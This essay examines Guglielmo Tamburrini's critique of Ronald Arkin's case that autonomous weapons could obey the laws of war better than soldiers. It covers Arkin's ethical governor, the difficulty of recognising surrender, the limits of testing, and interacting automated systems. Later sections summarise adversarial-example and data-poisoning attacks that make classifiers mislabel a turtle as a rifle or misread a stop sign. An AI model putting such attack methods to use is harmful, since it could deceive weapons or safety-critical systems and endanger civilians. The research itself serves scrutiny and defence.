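# Guglielmo Tamburrini's critique of Ronald Arkin's case for ethically superior robot soldiers

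## Arkin's argument that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that armed robots could one day obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. The US Army Research Office funded the underlying work, which produced a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), and the "ethical governor", software meant to block unlawful attacks. One of his critics is Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science and technology at the University of Naples Federico II and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Tamburrini's work is motivated by a question he poses in *Autonomia delle macchine intelligenti e autonomia dell'uomo* about how far the operation of autonomous machines must stay under human control and responsibility.

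### The weapons and the law

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The wording follows a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, and Arkin and Tamburrini both use this definition or one very close to it. In *On banning autonomous weapons systems*, Tamburrini (2016) writes of "task autonomy", a system's ability to perform a given task regularly, in a given environment, without help from another given system. Neither he nor Arkin uses "autonomy" to mean free will.

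This definition is broad enough to include weapons already in service. In *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* (2017), Tamburrini and the lawyer Daniele Amoroso give as examples Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets, and the British Brimstone missile when it searches a set area for armoured vehicles on its own. They prefer this definition to a British one that requires a machine to understand "higher level intent and direction". Hardly any existing weapon meets that condition, so regulation would have to wait for weapons that do.

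International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The law also protects anyone hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through capture, surrender, wounds, illness or unconsciousness. A soldier can therefore be a lawful target one moment and protected the next, and a robot must detect that change to obey the law.

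### The argument

Arkin, in *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, and again in 2013 in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Human soldiers often break the laws of war.
2. An autonomous weapon need only outperform soldiers in keeping those laws; it need not be perfect.
3. Robots need not protect themselves, and engineers can build them without fear, anger or the wish for revenge.
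4. Software can confine their use of force to what the law and the orders for a mission allow.
5. Autonomous weapons could therefore, in time, save civilian lives.

Arkin attributes the persistence of war crimes to heavy losses that provoke revenge, officer turnover too high for good leadership, inexperienced troops, unclear orders, and pressure to produce a high body count. Most of these causes act through the soldier's mind, and a robot has no such mind. A soldier who waits to see whether a figure at a window holds a rifle may die, whereas a robot can wait or move closer because its commander would lose only equipment if it were destroyed.

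Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe. He calls this failing "scenario fulfilment" and holds it partly responsible for the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also expects robots to have better sensors, to combine more information faster, and to report the misconduct of the soldiers beside them. The claim that robots will see better in the confusion of battle is a forecast, and is less certain than the claim that a machine needs no instinct of self-preservation, which is close to a truism. A robot that never panics can still misidentify an airliner as a fighter for other reasons.

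Arkin's claim is also narrower than its critics sometimes suggest. In an interview with Dabringer (2010) in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, he limits it to open, declared war in which civilians have been warned of attack, and excludes counterinsurgency and places with many civilians. His examples are hunting snipers and clearing urban buildings. These fit the restriction awkwardly, since civilians live in cities. He expects success "not soon and not easily", and supports a moratorium in the meantime. If robots did come to outperform soldiers, he thinks there might even be a moral duty to use them, much as Human Rights Watch has urged armies to use precision-guided munitions in cities.

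### The survey of troops in Iraq

*In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, an essay sympathetic to Arkin, notes that he bases his low opinion of human soldiers mainly on one survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office. The survey's final report is *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The team worked in Iraq from late August to early October 2006 and collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines.

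The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports that about 10 per cent of those surveyed admitted abusing noncombatants or damaging their property, and that fewer than half would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian. Misconduct rose with stress, and soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely as the rest to hit or kick a noncombatant. This last finding probably helps Arkin more than the 10 per cent figure does, because it links misconduct to a weakness that machines lack.

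The survey is limited as evidence of conduct because it counts people who admitted misconduct, not individual acts, and some will have kept quiet even on an anonymous form. The 10 per cent figure also groups beating a prisoner with breaking a door. The answer about reporting a comrade records what troops said they would do, which may differ from what they would actually do. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that troops with hostile thoughts had not acted on them, and she credited leadership and training. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who admitted misconduct, but she was right to distinguish attitudes from acts.

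The survey has two further gaps that matter more for Arkin's purpose. None of these figures measures how often troops fired on the wrong people, even though an autonomous weapon would take over the choice of whom to fire on. The survey also describes a counterinsurgency, the kind of war for which Arkin says he does not propose his robots. It shows that soldiers under strain mistreat civilians, but it gives no rate of unlawful attacks that a robot in a conventional war would have to beat.

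The Army did not draw Arkin's conclusion from the survey either. Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, explains that commanders asked the team to look at ethical behaviour, for the first time in these surveys, to improve training. The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), a report to Congress, accordingly covers strategies for teaching battlefield ethics. Arkin replies that atrocities have persisted despite every earlier improvement in law and training. That is true, but it does not establish the extent to which further training could reduce them.

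### Better than which soldier?

The second premise sounds modest, but how much it claims depends on which soldier the robot is compared with. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* takes the standard to be "performance above the level of the average human soldier". If ten of a hundred soldiers each commit one violation on a tour and the other ninety commit none, a hundred robots that commit five violations in total do better than the average soldier. They halve the number of victims, which is Arkin's point, but each robot is a worse risk than ninety of the hundred soldiers.

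Amoroso and Tamburrini instead use what they describe as the usual standard, under which an autonomous weapon complies with the law if it respects distinction and proportionality at least as well as "a competent and conscientious human soldier". That comparison excludes the ten offenders and most of the evidence from the Iraq survey. Arkin writes in *Ethical Robots in Warfare* that robots must adhere to the same laws as humans or stay off the battlefield. He compares them with soldiers to give a moral reason for building them, not to replace the law with the average soldier's conduct.

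The number of violations may also be the wrong measure. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow finds the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains stronger than critics have acknowledged, but he argues that the principle of distinction has foundations other than outcomes. If he is right, using a weapon could wrong the people it targets even if it led to fewer civilian deaths.

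### How the ethical governor works

Arkin proposes the governor as the mechanism that the fourth premise needs. It is named after James Watt's governor of 1788, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe it as a component added between the software that proposes the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It checks attacks that another program has already proposed and does not pick targets itself.

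Let P be the set of all responses open to the robot, and P_l-unethical the subset of lethal responses that break a rule. The governor must prevent any response ρ in P_l-unethical from reaching the weapons. It replaces each forbidden ρ with either the null response ø, so that nothing lethal happens, or a permissible alternative.

First, one program turns data from sensors, mission files and outside intelligence into evidence, which it updates on every cycle. The evidence takes the form of short logical statements, such as that the system has identified the target, that the target is inside the zone where attacks are allowed, or that the target is near a hospital. Another program fetches the constraints in force. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that tell troops when they may fire), while obligations to attack come only from the rules of engagement.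 Each constraint pairs a logical formula with a description that a human operator can read. For example, the formula that protects cultural property forbids an attack when "target discriminated" and "target within proximity of a cultural landmark" are both true.

The checks then run in a fixed order. The robot must have authority to use lethal force, military necessity must exist, and someone must have assumed responsibility. The robot's certainty about the target's identity must exceed a threshold that planners set before the mission; if it doesn't, the robot may manoeuvre for a better look. No prohibition may apply, and at least one obligation must, so the robot fires only when its orders require it, not whenever an attack would be lawful. If either condition fails, the governor suppresses the attack, reports the constraint responsible to the planning software so that it can replan, and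 advises the operator. If a target identified earlier is now hors de combat because he has surrendered or been wounded, a separate branch of the program reclassifies him as a noncombatant and calls on friendly forces to take him prisoner.

The governor checks proportionality last. It searches through the available combinations of weapon and release point, discards those that would break a prohibition, and estimates the deaths and damage the rest would cause. A table sets the tolerable collateral damage for each of five levels of military necessity: none at the lowest level, low at the second, medium at the third and fourth, and high at the fifth. If no combination stays within the limit, the robot does not fire.

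Arkin's group demonstrated a prototype in MissionLab, its simulator for robot missions. A simulated drone flew a set route with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. The researchers had its controller propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could stop an attack. In one scenario, the drone came upon enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor suppressed the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

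In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The drone's orders required it to engage convoys, and no rule prohibited the attack itself. The governor rejected bomb release points that would have damaged either building and chose one that spared both. The people in the taxi might still have died, which the table allowed at that level of necessity.

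### What the governor takes as given

The demonstration shows that a program can apply coded rules to labelled facts. It could not show much more, because the program did not produce the labels. In both scenarios, the drone had identified the enemy before the governor began its checks. The perception system gives the governor a category, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a number for how certain the classification is. If the system labels a wedding party's cars an enemy convoy with 95 per cent certainty, and the threshold is 90, every later check can run correctly and the drone can still bomb the wedding.

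The rest of the design has the same dependence. The governor must be given the location of the hospital, the number of people in the apartment building, the reach of a blast, and whether a man on the ground has surrendered. The demonstration used invented values for the weapons and for the table of tolerable damage. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge the central assumption and concede that accurate discrimination was beyond the state of the art in most situations. The published scenarios also did not present the same cases to soldiers, so they did not test the comparison between robots and soldiers on which the whole argument depends.

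### Where Tamburrini's objections fall

Tamburrini does not dispute that soldiers commit war crimes or that robots would lack fear. His objection, described above, is about whether robots should be compared with the conscientious soldier or the average one. In *Ethical and legal reasons for banning Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a set of lecture slides, Tamburrini (2017) restates the case for the weapons as a promise of more cautious firing, greater precision and fewer victims. He classes this as a "narrow approach to consequences" because it considers only the battlefield.

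Tamburrini objects on technical grounds to Arkin's premise that software can keep a robot's conduct lawful. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that compliance requires solving profound problems in robotics, including how to recognize surrender and deceptive intent, and they cite Arkin in support. Tamburrini adds that commanders should refuse such weapons until the risk of violating the law is low enough, which raises the question of how anyone would show that it is. He objects to Arkin's conclusion on different grounds, arguing that even weapons that saved lives in battle might make wars easier to start, or deny the people they kill a dignity that only a human decision can respect.

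The 2017 article cites Arkin on unsolved research problems, a moratorium and the hope of more accurate targeting, but never discusses the design of his "ethical governor". That phrase does not appear in the slides, and it appears in the article only in a footnote quoting the Holy See's delegation to a 2014 United Nations meeting, which said that programming an ethical governor, "even if possible, is not sufficient".

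The omission does little damage to Tamburrini's argument about distinction, since the fault he alleges lies in the inputs and rearranging the constraints would not correct a wrong label. A closer look would have complicated his case on proportionality. He and Amoroso argue that a commander weighs things no foreseeable machine can gauge, such as how killing civilians will affect the troops' morale. The governor looks up the answer in a table that people have filled in, without trying to gauge such things itself. It uses a level of necessity that officers would presumably have assigned in a real operation. People therefore exercise their judgement before the mission, about a situation that nobody has yet seen.

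## Whether a machine can tell lawful targets from protected people

The ethical governor takes as given the labels that mark people as lawful targets or protected persons. Tamburrini's technical objection is that no existing or foreseeable machine can sort people into these two groups across the range of situations that arise in war. He begins by explaining what it means to call a weapon autonomous.

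### Autonomy relative to an environment

Tamburrini (2018), in *Per la messa al bando delle armi autonome*, first treats task autonomy as a relation in which a system S can do a task c without help from another system S′. Most children over two, unlike a ten-month-old, can walk across a lawn without an adult's help. A factory robot may paint and assemble without help from the workers, but it cannot cook them lunch. A driverless car may navigate certain streets in Silicon Valley autonomously with respect to people while still depending on a positioning system.

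Tamburrini then adds the environment a in which S has to perform c, and faults the US Department of Defense's definition for leaving it out. The same weapon can be autonomous in one environment and not in another. Someone must therefore decide before each use whether the weapon works in that environment. He thinks this is so hard to decide in battle that the difficulty alone would justify a moratorium.

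His example is the SGR-A1, a fixed robotic gun turret that Samsung developed for the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. It can detect intruders more than a kilometre away. It can be set to wait for an operator's consent before firing or to fire without it, and it counts as an autonomous weapon only in the second mode. Nobody may enter the zone, and anyone found there counts as a potential target, so the turret only has to distinguish people from other moving things, such as animals and branches in the wind.

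The sentry cannot do much more than that, according to Tamburrini. He says it does not reliably distinguish an active fighter from a wounded one, or from one who surrenders in some way other than the stereotypical one of standing upright and facing the gun with raised hands. He also doubts that it could tell a fugitive heading for South Korea from someone advancing on the southern border with hostile intent. He reports no trial of the sentry and refers readers to Wikipedia for its description, so these are inferences from what the task demands, though plausible ones.

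Whether the SGR-A1 performs task c regularly also depends on how c is described. It may well do so if c is "fire at any person in the zone", but it does not if c is "attack only lawful targets", because a civilian who strays or flees into the zone is still a civilian. Closing the zone keeps most civilians away from the gun but does not improve the gun's ability to recognise the few who get in.

### Surrender, wounds and shared context

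On most battlefields, where people other than soldiers may be present, a weapon would have to spare medics, chaplains and ambulances, detect when a civilian loses protection by joining the fighting, and recognise anyone who is hors de combat. Amoroso and Tamburrini say this would require abilities such as recognising postures and gestures from any angle and in changing conditions, understanding emotional expressions, and working out in real time whether someone intends to deceive.

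Tamburrini makes this argument most fully in a chapter of *Dai droni alle armi autonome* (2023), edited by Francesca Farruggia. To program a machine to recognise surrender, an engineer would have to specify the perceptual cues that reveal it. But people surrender through signals, gestures and words, sometimes unconventional ones, and he doubts that anyone could clearly and exhaustively list the cues for all or even most of these. People don't need such a list because they tacitly share a cultural and anthropological context that helps them interpret what they see. A machine has only the cues, so it is liable to make gross errors. He concludes, as an educated guess, that current AI and robotics offer no general solution and that none seems close.

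The step about listing cues is weaker than it looks, because engineers can train a classifier on labelled examples instead of writing out rules. Tamburrini discusses such classifiers at length in the same chapter. Soldiers could not write an exhaustive list either, yet they recognise surrender. His argument therefore depends mainly on shared context, and that part is stronger. If a man walks forward holding a rifle above his head by its barrel, a classifier may label him "armed and approaching" rather than "surrendering". A human onlooker understands him by asking what else he could mean. Still, a foreign soldier may share little context with the people in front of him, so the human advantage is a matter of degree.

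*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) gives a different assessment of the difficulty. It describes the recognition of protective symbols, basic signs of surrender and perhaps people hors de combat as ranging from "easy to difficult, but not impossible". Its demonstration is an easy case, in which a standard detection algorithm finds the markings on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. Most protected people wear no such marking, as *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out, so a weapon would have to judge them by their condition and conduct. It would also have to distinguish them from soldiers lying in ambush, though a wounded man and a sniper may both be lying still in a ditch.

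Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) goes further than Tamburrini. It argues that telling a fearful civilian from a threatening combatant requires understanding the intentions behind a person's actions, and that a robot could not do this. Tamburrini makes no such claim about all possible robots. His claim is easier to defend, but technical progress could overturn it. He accepts this, writing in 2018 that the case for a moratorium depends on a contingent judgement about the state of the technology.

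### Proportionality and the commander who holds back

Amoroso and Tamburrini make a parallel argument about proportionality, using the example of a commander who can choose between two attacks. Option A would bring a substantial military advantage but would probably kill many civilians. Option B would hurt the enemy less and would be unlikely to harm any civilians. The commander decides that A satisfies the rule of proportionality but still rejects it. Knowing the troops and sharing their daily hardships, the commander judges that killing those civilians would damage the troops' morale so badly that it could keep the army from winning in the long run. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that a commander who left such a decision to a weapon would fail in a duty of command.

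The example does not quite support the conclusion that autonomous weapons would break the law. Option A is stipulated to be proportionate, so a machine that chose it would have complied. The commander's further concern is prudent, but the rule does not require it. In the 2023 chapter Tamburrini goes further and claims that judging proportionality itself requires assessing the effects on the troops' morale and on the enemy's behaviour. The rule would then cover the commander's worry, but its wording is "concrete and direct" military advantage, and a slow loss of morale is hard to fit under those words.

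The word "excessive" is a better ground for his view. Arkin's governor can look for the least harmful way to attack a target, but no sensor can determine whether the target is worth the deaths that remain. Tamburrini would therefore let AI systems support such judgements but leave commanders to make them. A commander could weigh even the troops' morale before launching the weapon, provided the situation did not change much in the meantime.

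### Arkin's admission of 2013

Tamburrini quotes Arkin himself on the difficulty of recognition. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin named "effective in situ target discrimination" and recognition of those hors de combat among the "profound technological challenges to be resolved". Tamburrini quotes this in 2018 and twice more in 2023. The quotation is useful to him because Arkin's own case depends on solving the problem. It also supports Tamburrini's call for a moratorium without requiring Arkin's readers to accept anything about human dignity or the risk of war.

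Arkin's admission is less gloomy in context. Two sentences earlier, he calls robots that obey the law better than soldiers "ultimately attainable", and a little later he sees "no fundamental scientific barriers" to building them. The quotation in Tamburrini's 2018 chapter reverses the order of two of Arkin's sentences and joins them with an ellipsis. It also cuts off the end of the sentence saying that deployment is not a short-term goal, where Arkin distinguishes current counterinsurgency from future wars between states. The edited quotation doesn't misstate Arkin's view of the technology in 2013, and Tamburrini reports in his main text that Arkin regards lawful robots as a long-term aim. But the quotation omits Arkin's confidence that the aim is achievable. The two agreed that machines could not yet tell lawful targets from protected people, but differed over how much to expect from research.

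### Soldiers make mistakes too

A defender of Arkin could object that humans also misread surrenders and shoot the wrong people, and that Arkin never promised a perfect machine. Tamburrini considers this objection legitimate but of little relevance for now, because AI perception has so far done decidedly worse than competent, well-trained soldiers, who may also carry technical aids to perception.

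Tamburrini's evidence for this is a single page in the April 2019 draft of a report to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, a body of legislators from the alliance's member states. The committee adopted the final version that October. *Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Tonin, 2019) is a policy survey, not an experiment, and covers the opportunities and challenges of AI for defence, from decision support to the technology gap between allies. Tamburrini does not say which task the soldiers and machines performed, under what conditions, or how much their results differed. His reply depends on this claim, but the evidence he gives for it is thin.

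The evidence is also dated. In 2018 Tamburrini repeated the engineer Lora Weiss's 2011 remark that a drone could not tell a sleeping dog from a dry bush at noon. In a 2023 chapter, he acknowledged that deep neural networks, the layered classifiers now common in machine vision, often label images very accurately and sometimes do so better than people. He now worried about their rare but bizarre errors, such as those that adversarial examples expose. Yet the chapter still ends its discussion of the law by quoting the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who wrote in 2010 that machines do not have the necessary abilities "now or in the foreseeable future".

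Tamburrini's 2019 comparison of machines with trained soldiers is unproven for the systems of 2026, because machine perception has changed too much since then. That does not make the opposite true, since accuracy on ordinary photographs is poor evidence that a machine can recognise a wounded man through smoke. A fair comparison would show soldiers and machines the same scenes, including unusual and feigned surrenders, and would count wrongful attacks separately from missed threats.

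More recent reports from Gaza bear only indirectly on this question. In *L'IA nell'azione bellica*, Tamburrini (2024) discusses an investigation by the magazines +972 and Local Call into Habsora and Lavender, two systems that the Israeli army reportedly used to list targets for bombing. He treats the report as a hypothesis and cites an estimate that a considerable share of the listed targets were errors. Human reviewers reportedly approved the lists in haste, under pressure to keep up with the machine. The estimate does not show that people would have compiled better lists, and recognising a surrender in progress is a different task from compiling a list. If the report is accurate, however, it shows that human review may not catch a machine's mistakes.

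Arkin's point that a robot can wait before firing gives him another answer, which a comparison of perception alone would miss. The law forbids wrongful attacks, not uncertainty, so a robot that identifies targets less accurately than a soldier might still kill fewer protected people if it held its fire in every doubtful case. It would also let more real enemies go. Arkin limits how far this caution can go, since he wants robots to outdo soldiers in lawfulness "without mission performance erosion". Caution also helps only when the machine's doubt is a good guide to its errors, because a robot won't wait if it is confident in a wrong identification.

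### Confining the weapon to narrow missions

If recognition is too hard in general, an army might use autonomous weapons only where it is easy. Arkin had something like this in mind when he wrote of "bounded morality", by which he meant that a robot would not need a human's full moral faculties in highly specific situations.

Tamburrini's account of autonomy supports part of this. He treats autonomy as relative to an environment, so a machine that fails in a crowded city may still work in a closed zone or over open sea. Amoroso and Tamburrini go further and allow full autonomy for some defensive weapons that attack only objects. Tamburrini's 2024 article also describes a similar proposal from the International Committee of the Red Cross. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, with limits on the area and duration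 of their use.

The importance of the concession depends on what the weapon attacks. An incoming rocket cannot surrender, so Iron Dome does not need to recognize surrender. Sharkey credits the Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles until it finds a radar to attack, with "a weak form of discrimination", but a radar may be on the roof of a school. A tank's crew may be trying to surrender. When the target is a single person, the difficulty remains even if an army keeps civilians out of the area, because any soldier there can be wounded or throw down his weapon at any moment.

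A commander must also judge whether the area still matches the planners' assumptions. If fighting drove refugees into the Korean zone, the SGR-A1 would still distinguish people from branches as well as before, but it would kill the refugees. Tamburrini's point about the environment therefore both supports and weakens the narrow-mission reply.

Arkin has proposed using robots to hunt snipers and clear buildings. The orders for these missions are narrow, but the robot would still have to recognise a wide range of behaviour, because both involve armed people at close quarters who may surrender. The reply is strongest for weapons that intercept rockets, where a robot's freedom from fear and revenge hardly matters. It is weakest for the encounters between soldiers and civilians that led Arkin to want ethical robots.

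## What tests can show about a weapon's behaviour in war

An army that confined an autonomous weapon to a narrow mission would still need evidence that the weapon could carry it out lawfully. Arkin accepts this and, according to Tamburrini's 2018 chapter, wants a moratorium to last until experiments show, with high probability, that the weapons respect the laws of war as well as competent, well-trained soldiers do. Tamburrini replies that designing such experiments is an unsolved problem.

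### An enemy who wants the weapon to fail

Engineers usually test a robot for surroundings they know. On an assembly line, they remove most sources of disturbance and can foresee the rest and reproduce them in trials, but on a battlefield each side tries to do things the other does not expect. In his chapter for Farruggia's volume, Tamburrini mentions surprise manoeuvres, hacking, jamming and spoofing. Jamming drowns out a signal the weapon needs, such as satellite positioning. Spoofing supplies a false one, so a weapon might miscalculate its position by a kilometre.

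Tamburrini therefore asks for a new kind of test, with a very wide range of disturbances, including some that the weapon has not been prepared for. Testers can plan such disturbances if they know about them and the weapon does not. For example, a team of specialists could play the enemy and try decoys, false signals and feigned surrenders. Testers could not meet the demand if it covered every possible surprise, because they cannot list events that nobody has foreseen. The team would test only the tricks it thought of, and a real enemy would have longer to look for others.

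The argument draws on Tamburrini's philosophy of science. In *Robot ethics*, Tamburrini (2009) analyses autonomy and responsibility by reflecting on models of how robots interact with their environment and on models of robots that learn. He returns to both subjects in his work on weapons, where he treats the environment and the machine's learned components as sources of unpredictable behaviour. His 2023 chapter adds a third source, the weapon's interaction with other automated systems.

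### How much a run of successes proves

A short calculation, offered as an illustration and not taken from Tamburrini, shows why the test conditions matter so much. Suppose that a weapon has a fixed probability p of making a wrongful attack in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

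(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

After 300 trials without a failure, testers could say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below about 1 per cent. Lowering that bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

An army could reach these numbers, and they make some kinds of bad evidence easy to expose. Amoroso and Tamburrini imagine a drone that fails to recognise civilian buildings with certain features in 5 per cent of test cases. The manufacturer falsifies the rate to 0.5 per cent to win a government contract. The defence secretary passes on no figure, only advice to take great care near civilian objects, and a commander sends the drone over a sparsely populated area, where it bombs a hospital. An independent laboratory that repeated the test 600 times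 would expect about three failures if the true rate were 0.5 per cent and about thirty if it were 5 per cent. The example therefore supports independent testing and full disclosure to commanders, but it does not show that testing is impossible.

The bound holds only if the trials are drawn from the conditions of use. Suppose the drone's failure rate is 1 per cent when nobody is trying to deceive it, but in battle one encounter in ten involves a disguise that fools it half the time. The overall failure rate is then 0.9 × 1 per cent plus 0.1 × 50 per cent, or 5.9 per cent. Thousands more trials without the disguise would not reveal this. Once the enemy learned that the disguise worked, they would use it more often and the rate would rise again. The testers have no fixed rate to estimate, because the rate depends partly on what the enemy chooses to do.

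Testers can also easily overestimate how independent their trials are. If a drone passes the same building 300 times in similar light, those passes are closer to one independent trial than to 300.

### Errors in learned components

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to minimise its errors on the labelled examples. As Tamburrini, Diego Latella and Gian Piero Siroli point out in another chapter of Farruggia's volume, the result depends on how well the examples represent what the classifier will later encounter, and good data are especially hard to obtain from battlefields. Training also makes the classifier so complicated that even its programmers cannot work out why a given input produced a given output. Testers therefore have to infer its reliability from its behaviour, whereas they might check the coded rules of Arkin's ethical governor step by step.

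Tamburrini uses two experiments to show how misleading that inference can be. Both involve adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often in ways people can't notice, so that a trained classifier gets them wrong.

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues tested a deep neural network that classified images. It correctly identified a school bus, but after the researchers made small, targeted changes to the image, it classified the bus as an ostrich. A person would still see the same bus, and the researchers had to magnify the changes ten times to make them visible in print. The network made the same mistake with an altered picture of a dog.

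In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues altered a physical object instead of a digital image. They 3D-printed a model turtle with small modifications that would not mislead a person. Their classifier had recognised ordinary model turtles with close to 100 per cent accuracy, but it labelled the modified turtle a rifle in some images and another wrong object in others.

The turtle is the more worrying case for the rule of distinction, because a weapon that misclassified a harmless object as a rifle could treat the person holding it as a combatant. Misclassifying a school bus as an ostrich would not cause a weapon to attack the bus, although the weapon might leave the children out of its estimate of civilian harm when it attacked something nearby. The turtle experiment is also closer to battlefield conditions, since an enemy can alter objects much more easily than the pixels inside a weapon's camera.

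Both experiments show that a classifier can score almost perfectly on ordinary inputs and still fail on inputs that look the same to a person. In war, an enemy has a motive to find those inputs. Neither experiment measured how often such errors occur when nobody is trying to cause them.

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, argue that such attacks have become practical. They describe how researchers used a cheap projector, a camera and a computer to change the light on a stop sign. A person could hardly see the difference, but an AI system read the sign as a 30 mph speed limit. An enemy might also corrupt, or "poison", the examples a weapon learns from, or probe a finished system for information about its training data and use that to deceive it.

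According to the article, no patch exists against altered inputs or poisoned data, because both exploit weaknesses inherent in deep learning. That judgement concerned the methods of 2022 and cannot settle how robust the classifiers of 2026 are. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had already begun a programme on defences against deception in 2019. Testers would have to design new attacks against each new classifier, as an enemy would. It would not be enough for the classifier to recognise the bus and the turtle that fooled earlier ones.

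Testers would also have to repeat their work whenever engineers retrained the weapon. Latella, Siroli and Tamburrini note that a neural network that learns a new task typically loses what it had learned before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. If an army updated its drones to recognise a new type of vehicle, last year's 300 successful trials would have tested a different classifier from the one now in use.

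### Interaction with other automated systems

A weapon that behaves predictably on its own may behave unpredictably when it meets another automated system. Tamburrini takes his examples from commerce. He attributes the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 9 per cent within minutes, to unforeseen interactions between automated systems. He adds that similar algorithms were the most likely cause of a sudden fall in the pound in October 2016.

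Tamburrini takes his other example from Sharkey. In April 2011 two online booksellers, bordeebook and profnath, were both offering *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992 that usually cost about $50. Each seller's program set its price based on the other's. Within a week, bordeebook's price had passed $23 million without anyone noticing.

Simple arithmetic can produce such a result. Suppose one program always sets its price at *a* times its rival's, and the other at *b* times the first one's. Each full round multiplies both prices by *ab*. If *ab* is even slightly greater than 1, the prices grow without limit, and a $50 price reaches $23 million in fewer than nineteen doublings. A tester who tried either program against a fixed rival price would have seen a sensible answer every time, because the fault appears only when the two run together.

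Sharkey asks what might happen if the complex algorithms controlling two hostile swarms of weapons interacted at high speed. An army cannot test this in advance because it does not have the enemy's software. It can test its own systems together, although Tamburrini considers communication among different autonomous weapons, and between them and soldiers, another unsolved engineering problem.

The analogy shows that such failures are possible, not that they are likely. Programmers could have capped the book's price with a single line of code, and an army could likewise limit how many shots a swarm may fire or how far it may travel. Such limits would contain the damage but wouldn't make the encounter predictable. An army also can't undo a missile strike the way a bookseller can correct an absurd price before anyone pays it.

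### Are soldiers more predictable?

Arkin's defenders can fairly ask why a machine should have to meet a stricter test than a human recruit does. Armies do not know exactly how a recruit will behave under fire either. They rely on training, discipline and long experience of how people act, and do not put each recruit through 300 trials.

Commanders can anticipate many human errors. They know that exhausted or frightened soldiers are more likely to shoot the wrong person, so they can rotate units or tighten orders. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who writes that autonomous weapons make errors in ways "completely alien to humans". For example, a classifier can mistake a turtle for a rifle, and an officer who has never seen it make such an error will not know which objects to keep out of its view.

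Machines with the same software also share its faults. If one soldier misreads a gesture, the soldier beside him may not, but a thousand drones with the same classifier may all misread it. Because the drones are alike, trials of one copy are evidence about every other copy, and engineers can correct a fault in all of them at once. But an enemy who finds a trick that works on one drone can use it against the whole fleet.

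Amoroso and colleagues argue that even if future autonomous weapons statistically match or outperform conscientious soldiers, they could still make disastrous errors in unfamiliar situations. On its own, this is a weak reply to Arkin. An accurate comparison of error rates would already include those disasters, and a civilian's death is equally bad whether the mistake that caused it was bizarre or ordinary. Their stronger point is that a human operator could act as a "fail-safe" and stop errors that are obvious to a person. If so, an autonomous weapon should be compared with a similar machine under human supervision, and outperforming an unaided soldier would not be enough.

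The fail-safe has weaknesses too, as the same article acknowledges. In one experiment, researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck on a road. The classifier still identified the truck, but its explanation referred only to the cloudy sky. An operator who relied on such explanations could wrongly approve or reject an attack. Supervision would also need testing under attack, with real operators and realistic time limits.

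### A tolerated level of error

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, offer the most developed account of how much error would be acceptable. They start from ordinary engineering, where every system has a "tolerance level", meaning how reliable it ought to be. The level depends on the cost of building the system, its value, the harm its failure would do and who would suffer it. A bridge might have to carry five-ton vehicles for a hundred years in temperatures from −20 to +50 degrees. Its engineers need not make it strong enough for a flood expected once in 300 years if the money would do more good elsewhere.

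For some products, a single failure does not show whether the product meets its standard. If one patient hallucinates after taking the antimalarial drug mefloquine, a regulator still needs to know how many others took it and what happened to them. Simpson and Müller treat autonomous weapons the same way, and say public authorities have a duty to regulate their design and manufacture. They accept that it could be permissible to use a weapon that attacked, say, one non-combatant for every hundred combatants.

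Simpson and Müller permit an army to use robots only if the other side's civilians face a lower risk of unjust death than they would from an entirely human force, and only if that risk is as low as technology can feasibly make it. A robot slightly safer than soldiers would therefore fail the standard if engineers could build a much safer one. Simpson and Müller do not base this permission on a simple total of lives saved, because an army that replaces soldiers with robots removes a risk from its own side, and it would wrong the other side's civilians if it did so by putting them in greater danger.

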